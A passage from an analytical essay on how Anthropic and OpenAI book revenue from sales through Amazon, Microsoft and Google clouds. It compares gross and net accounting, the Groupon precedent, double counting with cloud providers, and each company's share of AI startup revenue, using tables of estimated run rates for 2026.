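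Alternatively, Dresser may have deducted more than the fee. When OpenAI booked an Azure sale, it left out everything Microsoft kept, which presumably included the cost of running the model. Treating Claude sales on Bedrock the same way would mean deducting Amazon's computing charges as well as its distribution fee. The table compares these deductions. The last two rows assume that partners receive half of the gross profit, and use SemiAnalysis's estimates of Anthropic's margin for 2025 and for May 2026.

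| What comes off the $30 billion | Part of cloud sales | Deduction | Run rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner fees at the 2025 rate | 16% | $2.3 billion | $27.7 billion |
| Partner fees at the first-half 2026 rate | 35% | $5.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
| OpenAI's figure | 56% | $8.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| Fees and computing, at a 65% margin | 67.5% | $9.7 billion | $20.3 billion |
| Fees and computing, at a 38% margin | 81% | $11.7 billion | $18.3 billion |

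OpenAI's $8 billion figure is more than the fees alone but less than the fees and computing costs combined, so if both should be deducted, Dresser understated the overstatement. Deducting computing costs makes sense only if Amazon is the principal and buys the right to offer Claude as part of its own service. If Anthropic is the principal, the servers are an ordinary cost, like those it uses for direct customers, and no accounting method would deduct them from revenue.

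Applying an assumed partner share of 27% to the whole $30 billion, including direct sales, would be a simpler mistake and would also produce about $8 billion ($8.1 billion). No published evidence shows that OpenAI did this, but Rolfes (2026), in the PitchBook note *OpenAI*, made a similar adjustment, taking 30% off Anthropic's entire run rate to make it comparable with OpenAI's. With 48% of sales going through clouds, that would mean partners kept more than 60% of cloud sales.

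The size of the deduction greatly affects how the two companies' valuations compare. When Rolfes wrote in July, private investors valued OpenAI at 34.1 times its run rate and Anthropic at 20.5 times. Rolfes attributed most of this difference to accounting, since a 30% deduction raises Anthropic's multiple to about 29. But partner fees were about 17% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half, and deducting 17% raises the multiple only to about 25. On that basis, accounting explains less than a third of the difference, and investors valued OpenAI's revenue considerably more highly for other reasons.

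By May, when Anthropic's run rate was $47 billion, partner fees at 17% of revenue had grown to the $8 billion a year that Dresser claimed. On October's run rate of $81 billion, they would be almost $14 billion. But $8 billion was too high for the earlier run rate that Dresser was criticising, because it was 27% of that run rate rather than 17%.

### The appeal to public-company standards

Dresser also argued that OpenAI's figures are closer to what a public company would have to report. Anthropic has since gone public, and it kept gross booking in its prospectus. A prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, so an auditor accepted this treatment for 2025. The audit and the SEC's review do not prove that the treatment is right, but they make it hard to argue that a public company could not report this way.

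Rolfes was more even-handed than Dresser in April, telling Morningstar that neither company was "reporting on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit". This is fair as a remark about run rates, because auditors examine recognised revenue instead. Both gross booking and OpenAI's 2025 revenue have now been audited.

Axios expects the SEC's correspondence with Anthropic to include the company's justification for its accounting. The letters could show whether SEC staff questioned the accounting for cloud sales, and perhaps which contract terms Anthropic relied on. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing such letters, so for a listing on November 19 they would appear in mid-December at the earliest.

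### Groupon's change in 2011

Groupon, which sold discount vouchers for restaurants, spas and other local businesses, is the best-known case of a company that had to stop booking revenue gross before its IPO. Its registration statement of June 2011 reported 2010 revenue of $713 million, the amount customers had paid for vouchers. SEC staff questioned this. In September, Groupon filed an amendment that counted only what it kept after paying the merchants, and described the change as the correction of an error. Revenue for 2010 fell to $313 million, while the operating loss stayed the same. Groupon went public in November.

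The change removed 56% of Groupon's revenue, coincidentally the same percentage that Anthropic's partners would have to keep for Dresser's claim to be true. But Groupon's change applied to nearly all of its sales, while only about half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies. Deducting partner fees would have lowered Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 by 17%.

Groupon was an agent because the merchants supplied what customers were buying. A customer who bought a $25 voucher for a $50 dinner wanted the dinner, which the restaurant had to cook. Groupon did not buy vouchers in advance, so it had little inventory risk. It charged the customer's card and promised refunds to people who were unhappy with a deal, but these features of a principal were not enough to make it one.

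Groupon applied older guidance that relied more on a list of indicators, but the current rule would lead to the same result. In one of FASB's examples for that rule, a website much like Groupon sells discounted restaurant vouchers, keeps 30% of the price and helps with complaints. FASB treats the website as an agent because the vouchers do not exist until a customer buys one, so the website never controls them.

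When a customer buys Claude through Bedrock, Amazon is in Groupon's position and Anthropic is in the restaurant's. Amazon brings in the customer, collects the money and keeps a share, while Anthropic made the model, sets the price and has the contract with the customer. The precedent supports Anthropic more than OpenAI, because Groupon, the intermediary, had to switch to net booking, not the business whose product it sold.

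The comparison is imperfect because Amazon runs the servers on which Claude produces its answers, whereas Groupon had no part in preparing the dinner. If Amazon's contract with Anthropic gives Amazon real control over that service, Amazon could be the principal, and Anthropic would be closer to a supplier that sells a restaurant its ingredients. In that case, Anthropic would have to restate its revenue, much as Groupon did.

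The timing also slightly favours Anthropic. Groupon changed its accounts less than four months after it filed. Anthropic submitted its draft confidentially on June 1, 2026, which gave SEC staff nearly five months to raise objections before the public version appeared on October 26. That version still booked the cloud sales gross. The staff may have asked about those sales and accepted the answer, or may have concentrated on other parts of the accounts.

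## How the cloud companies book the same sales

When a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue. If Anthropic is right that it is the principal, Amazon should report only the distribution fee and computing charge that Anthropic pays it. The two companies' combined revenue then exceeds what the customer spent, although both sets of accounts are correct.

### Amazon's side of a Claude sale

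Amazon provides two services in this sale, and the accounting rule treats them separately. It finds and bills the customer as Anthropic's agent, so its revenue from that service is the fee. It also sells computing to Anthropic, and it is the principal for that service because it runs the servers.

The table shows one sale in both sets of accounts. It uses the same invented amounts as the first example, a $30 fee and $40 of computing, plus an assumed $30 cost to Amazon for running the servers.

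| $100 of Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic's accounts | Amazon's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's payment | $100 revenue | – |
| Computing charge | $40 expense | $40 revenue |
| Distribution fee | $30 expense | $30 revenue |
| Cost of running the servers | – | $30 expense |
| Total revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Left for other costs and profit | $30 | $40 |

Amazon could pass on the full $100 and bill Anthropic for $70, or keep $70 and pass on $30. Its revenue would be $70 either way.

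Amazon has to apply the control test itself, so it could in principle disagree with Anthropic. If it decided it controlled Claude on Bedrock, it would report the full $100 too and record Anthropic's share as an expense.

Google should book Claude sales the same way as Amazon. But Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that Google's cloud business may also have received one-off royalties on its TPU chips, which Anthropic bought through the chip company Broadcom. Growth in Google's cloud revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much Claude it sells.

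Microsoft's reported revenue depends on which model its customer chooses, even if the customer spends the same amount. If the customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft is the principal and should report $100. If the customer spends $100 on Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, Microsoft should report only its fee and any computing charge, or $70 on the amounts above.

### Estimates of Bedrock's revenue and margin

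In May 2026 Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that Bedrock had a run rate of $5.5 billion and that at least 80% to 90% of its customers used Anthropic's models. The revenue estimate is consistent with a figure from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who put AWS's AI run rate at more than $15 billion for the first quarter, according to a Reuters report cited in Ed Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. SemiAnalysis attributes 37% of AWS's AI revenue to Bedrock, up from 9% a year earlier, and 37% of $15 billion is about $5.5 billion.

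SemiAnalysis also estimates that Bedrock had an operating margin of about 55% in the first quarter. It calculates that Bedrock brought in only 4% of AWS's revenue but 30% of AWS's year-over-year increase in gross profit. The firm expected Bedrock to reach 53% of AWS's AI revenue in the second quarter. These numbers come from SemiAnalysis's own model, not from Amazon's accounts.

Judging by its 55% margin estimate, SemiAnalysis probably counts only Amazon's fees and computing charges as Bedrock's revenue, not everything customers pay. On the earlier assumption of a 65% margin and an even split of the gross profit, Amazon receives $67.50 of a $100 sale. A 55% margin on that amount is about $37, which leaves about $30 to run the servers. A 55% margin on the full $100 would leave only $45 to cover both the servers and Anthropic's part. If the servers cost $30, Anthropic would get $15, less than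 half of the $32.50 it would get from the even split.

Google Cloud's margin is a poor benchmark for Bedrock's because it includes revenue from Gemini models but excludes shared AI research costs, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, records elsewhere. Those costs made up most of a $5.4 billion expense line in the first quarter of 2026, according to Ontiveros and colleagues.

### Microsoft's $24.1 billion from OpenAI

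Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 30, 2026, "inclusive of revenue-sharing payments", according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026). That was 7% of its total revenue of $331.8 billion. Microsoft disclosed the sum because its stake, now about 25%, makes OpenAI a related party, and accounting rules require companies to report transactions with related parties.

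The annual report does not separate the revenue share from the rest, which the Polish technology site CentrumXP describes as Azure services. That description fits what OpenAI is known to buy from Microsoft.

OpenAI's revenue limits how large the revenue share can be. OpenAI earned about $8.8 billion in the second half of 2025 and $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It is very unlikely to have earned more than $10 billion in the second quarter, since its run rate was still about $40 billion later in the summer. Its revenue over Microsoft's fiscal year was therefore at most $24.5 billion, and a 20% share of that is $4.9 billion. If OpenAI paid only about 12% of its revenue, as the leaked documents for 2025 suggest, and its sales did not grow in the second quarter, the share was about $2.5 billion. The revenue share was therefore probably between 10% and 20% of the $24.1 billion, and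 at least $19 billion was for services.

The $24.1 billion excludes what Azure customers pay Microsoft to use OpenAI's models, because that revenue comes from the customers, not from OpenAI. It also excludes $6.5 billion of net gains on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which came mostly from OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft reported those gains as other income rather than revenue.

OpenAI has since become a larger customer. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 30, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. In the previous fiscal year, no customer had accounted for more than 10%. OpenAI's run rate was just under $50 billion in September, so the revenue share for the quarter was at most about $2.5 billion, which leaves at least about $7.5 billion for services. Azure's revenue that quarter was $33.2 billion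 (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, 2026). If all the services were on Azure, OpenAI accounted for at least about 23% of Azure's revenue.

OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. If Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI rose steadily through the fiscal year and up to the next quarter's $10 billion, it was about $8 billion in the June quarter, and the unpaid bills equaled a little over two months of revenue. Microsoft usually requires payment within 30 to 60 days, so OpenAI may pay some bills, perhaps including the revenue share, more slowly than other customers.

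### Why some dollars count twice

Adding an AI company's revenue to a cloud company's AI revenue overstates what customers spent. The excess equals whatever one company pays the other:

combined revenue = customer spending + payments between the two companies

The next table applies this to four kinds of sale. The computing charge is again an invented $40, and the Claude fee is an invented $30.

| A customer spends $100 on | AI company's revenue | Cloud company's revenue | Combined |
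|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | $100 | $70 | $170 |
| A ChatGPT subscription | $100 | $60 | $160 |
| OpenAI models on Azure, before April 27, 2026 | $20 | $100 | $120 |
| OpenAI models on Azure, since then | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Net booking reduces double counting but does not always remove it. When OpenAI reported only its $20 share of a $100 Azure sale, Microsoft had already reported that $20 as part of the full $100. The double counting on these sales ended only when Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of them.

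This overlap is normal between a business and its suppliers. The money a baker spends on flour comes out of the baker's revenue and is also counted in the miller's. If the two companies belonged to the same group, the group's accounts would leave out payments between them. Microsoft's accounts leave out payments between its subsidiaries, but OpenAI is not a Microsoft subsidiary.

The overlap between OpenAI and Microsoft is large. In 2025, OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $17.2 billion of expenses with Microsoft. Together these come to about $30 billion, more than twice what OpenAI took in from its customers and partners.

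OpenAI's expenses with Microsoft exceeded its entire revenue by $4.1 billion, so it must have covered the difference with investors' money or left it unpaid at year-end. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI therefore includes both customers' money that OpenAI has already counted as its own revenue and money that no customer has spent on AI.

For Anthropic, the overlap in the first half of 2026 was at most about $11.7 billion, the sum of its partner fees and computing costs. The overlap with the cloud companies alone was smaller, because Anthropic also buys computing from other suppliers.

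### Zitron's concentration argument

In May 2026, Zitron argued in Where's Your Ed At that most of the cloud companies' AI revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. He estimated that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue and Anthropic for about 80% of Amazon's.

The Microsoft estimate starts from an AI run rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year, which Microsoft announced on its earnings call for the March 2026 quarter. From this, Zitron calculated a run rate of $16.6 billion a year earlier, or about $4.15 billion a quarter. Leaked figures showed that OpenAI had spent $2.947 billion on inference with Azure, or 71% of that quarterly figure.

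But Zitron seems to have used the wrong quarter. The article gives quarterly inference spending of $2.075 billion, $2.947 billion and $3.648 billion, which add up to the $8.67 billion that Zitron had earlier reported for the first nine months of 2025. The $2.947 billion therefore belongs to the June quarter, while the revenue is for the March quarter. Using the $2.075 billion for March lowers OpenAI's part to 50%, not counting any spending on training or the revenue share.

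Microsoft's later disclosures support the 70% estimate better than Zitron's calculation does. Assuming steady growth, Microsoft earned about $6.5 billion from OpenAI in the March 2026 quarter. Microsoft's AI revenue run rate of $37 billion is about $9.25 billion a quarter, so OpenAI would account for about 70% of it. If that AI revenue does not include the revenue share, the figure is closer to 58%. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, August 2026) also reported an estimate of around 70%, citing Microsoft's filings.

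The evidence for Amazon is weaker because it relies on a guess about growth. Zitron took Anthropic's AWS spending of $518.9 million in one month of 2025, which is $6.2 billion a year, and assumed that it had since doubled to $12 billion. That would be 80% of Amazon's $15 billion AI run rate.

SemiAnalysis's figures are consistent with the 80% figure but don't confirm it. If 85% of Bedrock's revenue came from Claude, those sales would provide about 31% of AWS's AI revenue. To reach 80%, Anthropic would also have to account for more than three quarters of the AI revenue that AWS earns outside Bedrock, mostly by renting out servers.

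Google does not publish its AI revenue, so Zitron could not calculate a percentage for it. He instead pointed out that Google Cloud's growth sped up at about the same time as Anthropic's. The timing is consistent with Anthropic contributing to Google Cloud's growth, but Google Cloud also sells office software and ordinary computing, which could also explain it.

These percentages show how much of a cloud company's AI revenue comes from one customer. Most of that money pays for computing, so the percentages don't measure revenue shares. Even without a revenue share, Microsoft would have earned at least $19 billion from OpenAI in fiscal 2026. The percentages also don't show how much of a $100 Claude sale Amazon keeps, because Amazon could depend heavily on Anthropic's computing purchases even if it charged no distribution fee.

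Zitron also called the relationships circular, because the cloud companies invest in AI companies that then buy their services. Microsoft's investment explains only part of its revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft had put a total of $11.9 billion into OpenAI by June 2026, less than half of what it earned from OpenAI in that fiscal year alone, so most of the money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

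Anthropic's payments for computing also depend less on sales than distribution fees do. Its amended prospectus sets minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If customers stopped buying Claude through Bedrock, Amazon would lose its distribution fee immediately, but Anthropic would still owe the minimum for the computing capacity Amazon delivers. But Zinner points out that a right to payment does not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money.

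## The 89% share of AI startup revenue after partners are paid

The Information's tally of AI startup revenue in May 2026 attributed 89% of the total to Anthropic and OpenAI, including the money they owe their partners. Deducting a fifth of the two companies' revenue lowers that share only to about 87%, because the other startups are so much smaller. The deductions matter more for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, since applying them to only one company can change which has more revenue.

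### What The Information counted

*Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, by Efrati and Palazzolo, adds up the run rates of 34 leading startups that sell AI applications or access to the models behind them. The total was nearly $80 billion, or $6.6 billion a month, up 112% in six months. Anthropic and OpenAI's share rose 4.5 percentage points over the same period, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026).

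These percentages imply that the 34 startups had a combined run rate of about $38 billion six months earlier, including about $32 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI. By May, the two companies' combined run rate had grown by more than 120%, to about $71.2 billion, while that of the other 32 had grown by about 50%, to $8.8 billion.

The 32 smaller startups averaged $275 million each, though some were growing fast. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Devin, grew from about $73 million in June 2025 to more than $500 million, according to Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean news site DigitalToday. The search company Perplexity and the voice company ElevenLabs had also passed $500 million since December, joining the coding app Cursor. A startup with $500 million accounts for about 0.6% of the total.

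The 89% is a share of startup revenue, not of all customer spending on AI. The tally left out public companies and startups that rent out Nvidia servers. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports that Microsoft had earned at least $6 billion from its Copilot apps, which partly run on OpenAI models that Microsoft uses for free. If that were a year's sales, adding it to the total would lower the two companies' share to about 83%, a larger change than the partner payments make. Adding Google's Gemini sales would lower it further.

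The Information also cautioned that Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures were "somewhat inflated", in MediaPost's wording, because both companies share a material amount of revenue with partners. MediaPost writes that OpenAI shared 20% of its revenue with Microsoft "until recently", but the April 2026 amendment kept that percentage.

According to MediaPost, Anthropic accounted for about half of the $80 billion and had recently passed OpenAI. If Anthropic had exactly half, OpenAI's part of the two companies' 89% share would be about $31 billion. That looks a little high, because OpenAI's revenue for the whole second quarter was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. If OpenAI's run rate in mid-May was $27 billion, Anthropic's was about $44 billion. That is still roughly half of the total, and it fits Anthropic's rise from a run rate of $30 billion in early April to $47 billion in late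 May.

One aggregator attributes $55 billion to OpenAI and $15 billion to Anthropic. This split cannot be right, because Anthropic had just passed OpenAI, and $15 billion is half the run rate Anthropic had announced in April.

### Taking out the partners' part

Deducting 20% from both companies' revenue is a reasonable approximation. OpenAI's contract rate is 20%, and Anthropic paid its partners 17% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

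| | As counted | After deducting 20% from the two leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $71.2 billion | $57.0 billion |
| The other 32 startups | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Total | $80.0 billion | $65.8 billion |
| Share of Anthropic and OpenAI | 89% | 86.6% |

The share falls by much less than 20% because the deduction shrinks the total as well as the two companies' part of it:

share after the deduction = share × (1 − deduction) ÷ (1 − share × deduction)

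If Anthropic pays partners 17% of its revenue and OpenAI pays 20%, the two companies' share of AI startup revenue is also about 87%, whether Anthropic's part of the tally was $40 billion or $44 billion. Partners would have to take about a third of the two companies' revenue for that share to fall to 84.5%, its level six months earlier, and about half for it to fall to 80%.

Partner payments do not explain the rise in the share either. With the same 20% deduction, the earlier share would have been about 81%, so the two companies would have gained about five percentage points instead of 4.5.

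The calculation assumes that the other 32 startups keep everything they report. Some of them may also pay partners, such as app stores. If the 32 together paid partners 20% of their revenue too, the share would return to 89%.

### Application makers that buy models

The $80 billion also counts some customer spending twice. Hwang writes that most AI applications run at least partly on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. If a customer pays $100 for a coding app whose maker spends $40 on Claude, the total includes both the app maker's $100 and Anthropic's $40.

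Suppose the 32 smaller startups spent half of their revenue on the two leaders' models. The overlap would be $4.4 billion, and customers would have spent $75.6 billion rather than $80 billion. The effect on the 89% depends on whose revenue the overlap comes out of:

- Removing it from Anthropic and OpenAI, because customers paid the application makers, lowers the share to about 88%.
- Removing it from the application makers, because they passed the money on, raises the share to about 94%.

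Salesforce, ServiceNow and other large software companies also buy models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The tally counts their payments only once, because it excludes these companies' own sales.

This overlap is relevant to a debate among investors over whether model companies or application makers will capture most of the value in AI. Hwang and The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* name the venture capital firm Sequoia among those who favour the model companies. MediaPost instead reports that Sequoia expects models to become commodities and applications to hold the lasting value. The tally gives some support to the case for model companies, and deducting partner payments hardly weakens that support. But the tally measures sales, and a large share of sales does not show which companies will be profitable.

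### Anthropic and OpenAI on the same basis in April 2026

Anthropic's run rate passed $30 billion in early April, and OpenAI's was more than $25 billion in late February, according to Forbes figures cited by MarketScale. The table starts from these figures and deducts Anthropic's partner fees at about 35% of cloud sales, the rate derived from its prospectus, and OpenAI's payment to Microsoft at 20%. The last two rows use the $22 billion that OpenAI's April memo implied for Anthropic.

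| Basis | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as reported | $30 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Only Anthropic's partner fees deducted | $25 billion | $25 billion | none |
| Both companies' payments deducted | $25 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| OpenAI's figure for Anthropic, OpenAI as reported | $22 billion | $25 billion | –$3 billion |
| OpenAI's figure for Anthropic, OpenAI after the 20% | $22 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |

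Subtracting only Anthropic's partner fees eliminates its $5 billion lead over OpenAI, but subtracting OpenAI's partner payment as well puts Anthropic ahead again. Even with OpenAI's low figure for Anthropic, Anthropic leads by $2 billion after both deductions.

This result depends on OpenAI's stated run rate including Microsoft's 20% share, as The Information reports. If Reuters is right that it excludes that share, OpenAI kept the full $25 billion. The companies would then have been about level using the prospectus rate, and OpenAI would have been $3 billion ahead using OpenAI's figure for Anthropic.

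The comparison also depends on the size of OpenAI's payment, which the low estimate for 2025 put at about 12% of revenue rather than 20%. At 12%, OpenAI would have kept $22 billion in April, the same amount that OpenAI implied for Anthropic but $3 billion less than the Anthropic figure based on the prospectus.

The starting figures are less of a problem, although they are more than a month apart. With a run rate of $24 billion, OpenAI would keep about $19 billion after paying out 20%. If its run rate had already reached the second-quarter average of about $27 billion, it would have kept $21.4 billion, still less than both figures for Anthropic. At a fee rate of 25%, which may be closer to the early spring rate, Anthropic would have kept about $26.4 billion.

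### The latest quarterly revenue

Anthropic passed OpenAI slightly later in recognised revenue than in run rate. In the first quarter, OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion, while Anthropic's was $4.73 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. OpenAI first fell behind in the second quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

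OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with Anthropic's $16.956 billion. OpenAI gave its figure to investors on November 10, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed it to a person familiar with the matter. The table deducts 17% from Anthropic's revenue and 20% from OpenAI's in every quarter.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
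|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reported | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI, reported | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Anthropic, after partner fees | $3.9 billion | $9.6 billion | $14.1 billion |
| OpenAI, after the 20% | $4.6 billion | $5.4 billion | $8.0 billion |

OpenAI was ahead in the first quarter and Anthropic in the next two, with or without the deductions. The share of Anthropic's revenue that went to partners probably varied between quarters, but not by enough to change the order. Even with nothing deducted from OpenAI's revenue, partners would have had to take 41% of all Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to put OpenAI ahead.

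A harsher test is to count only a fifth of Anthropic's cloud sales, as OpenAI did with its Azure sales. If cloud sales were still 48% of Anthropic's revenue, counting them this way would reduce its third-quarter revenue to about $10.4 billion, slightly more than OpenAI reported before paying Microsoft.

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% from the second quarter to the third, slightly faster than Anthropic's 47%. In the previous quarter, OpenAI had grown by 18% and Anthropic by 144%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. Nolan reports that Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter growth by about $600 million. Without them, it would have grown by about 52%. Anthropic's lead in dollars still widened, from $4.9 billion to $7.0 billion.

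The companies looked much closer in September on a gross basis. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's run rate had reached almost $70 billion. Anthropic's was about $71 billion by the end of the month. OpenAI appeared to be ahead in Mills's article because the figure given for Anthropic, about $65 billion, was from July.

After partner payments, the gap between the two companies was wide again in September. OpenAI's run rate, calculated by its usual method, was about $50 billion, of which it would keep about $40 billion at the 20% rate. Anthropic would keep about $59 billion of its $71 billion if partner fees took the same share of its revenue as in the first half.
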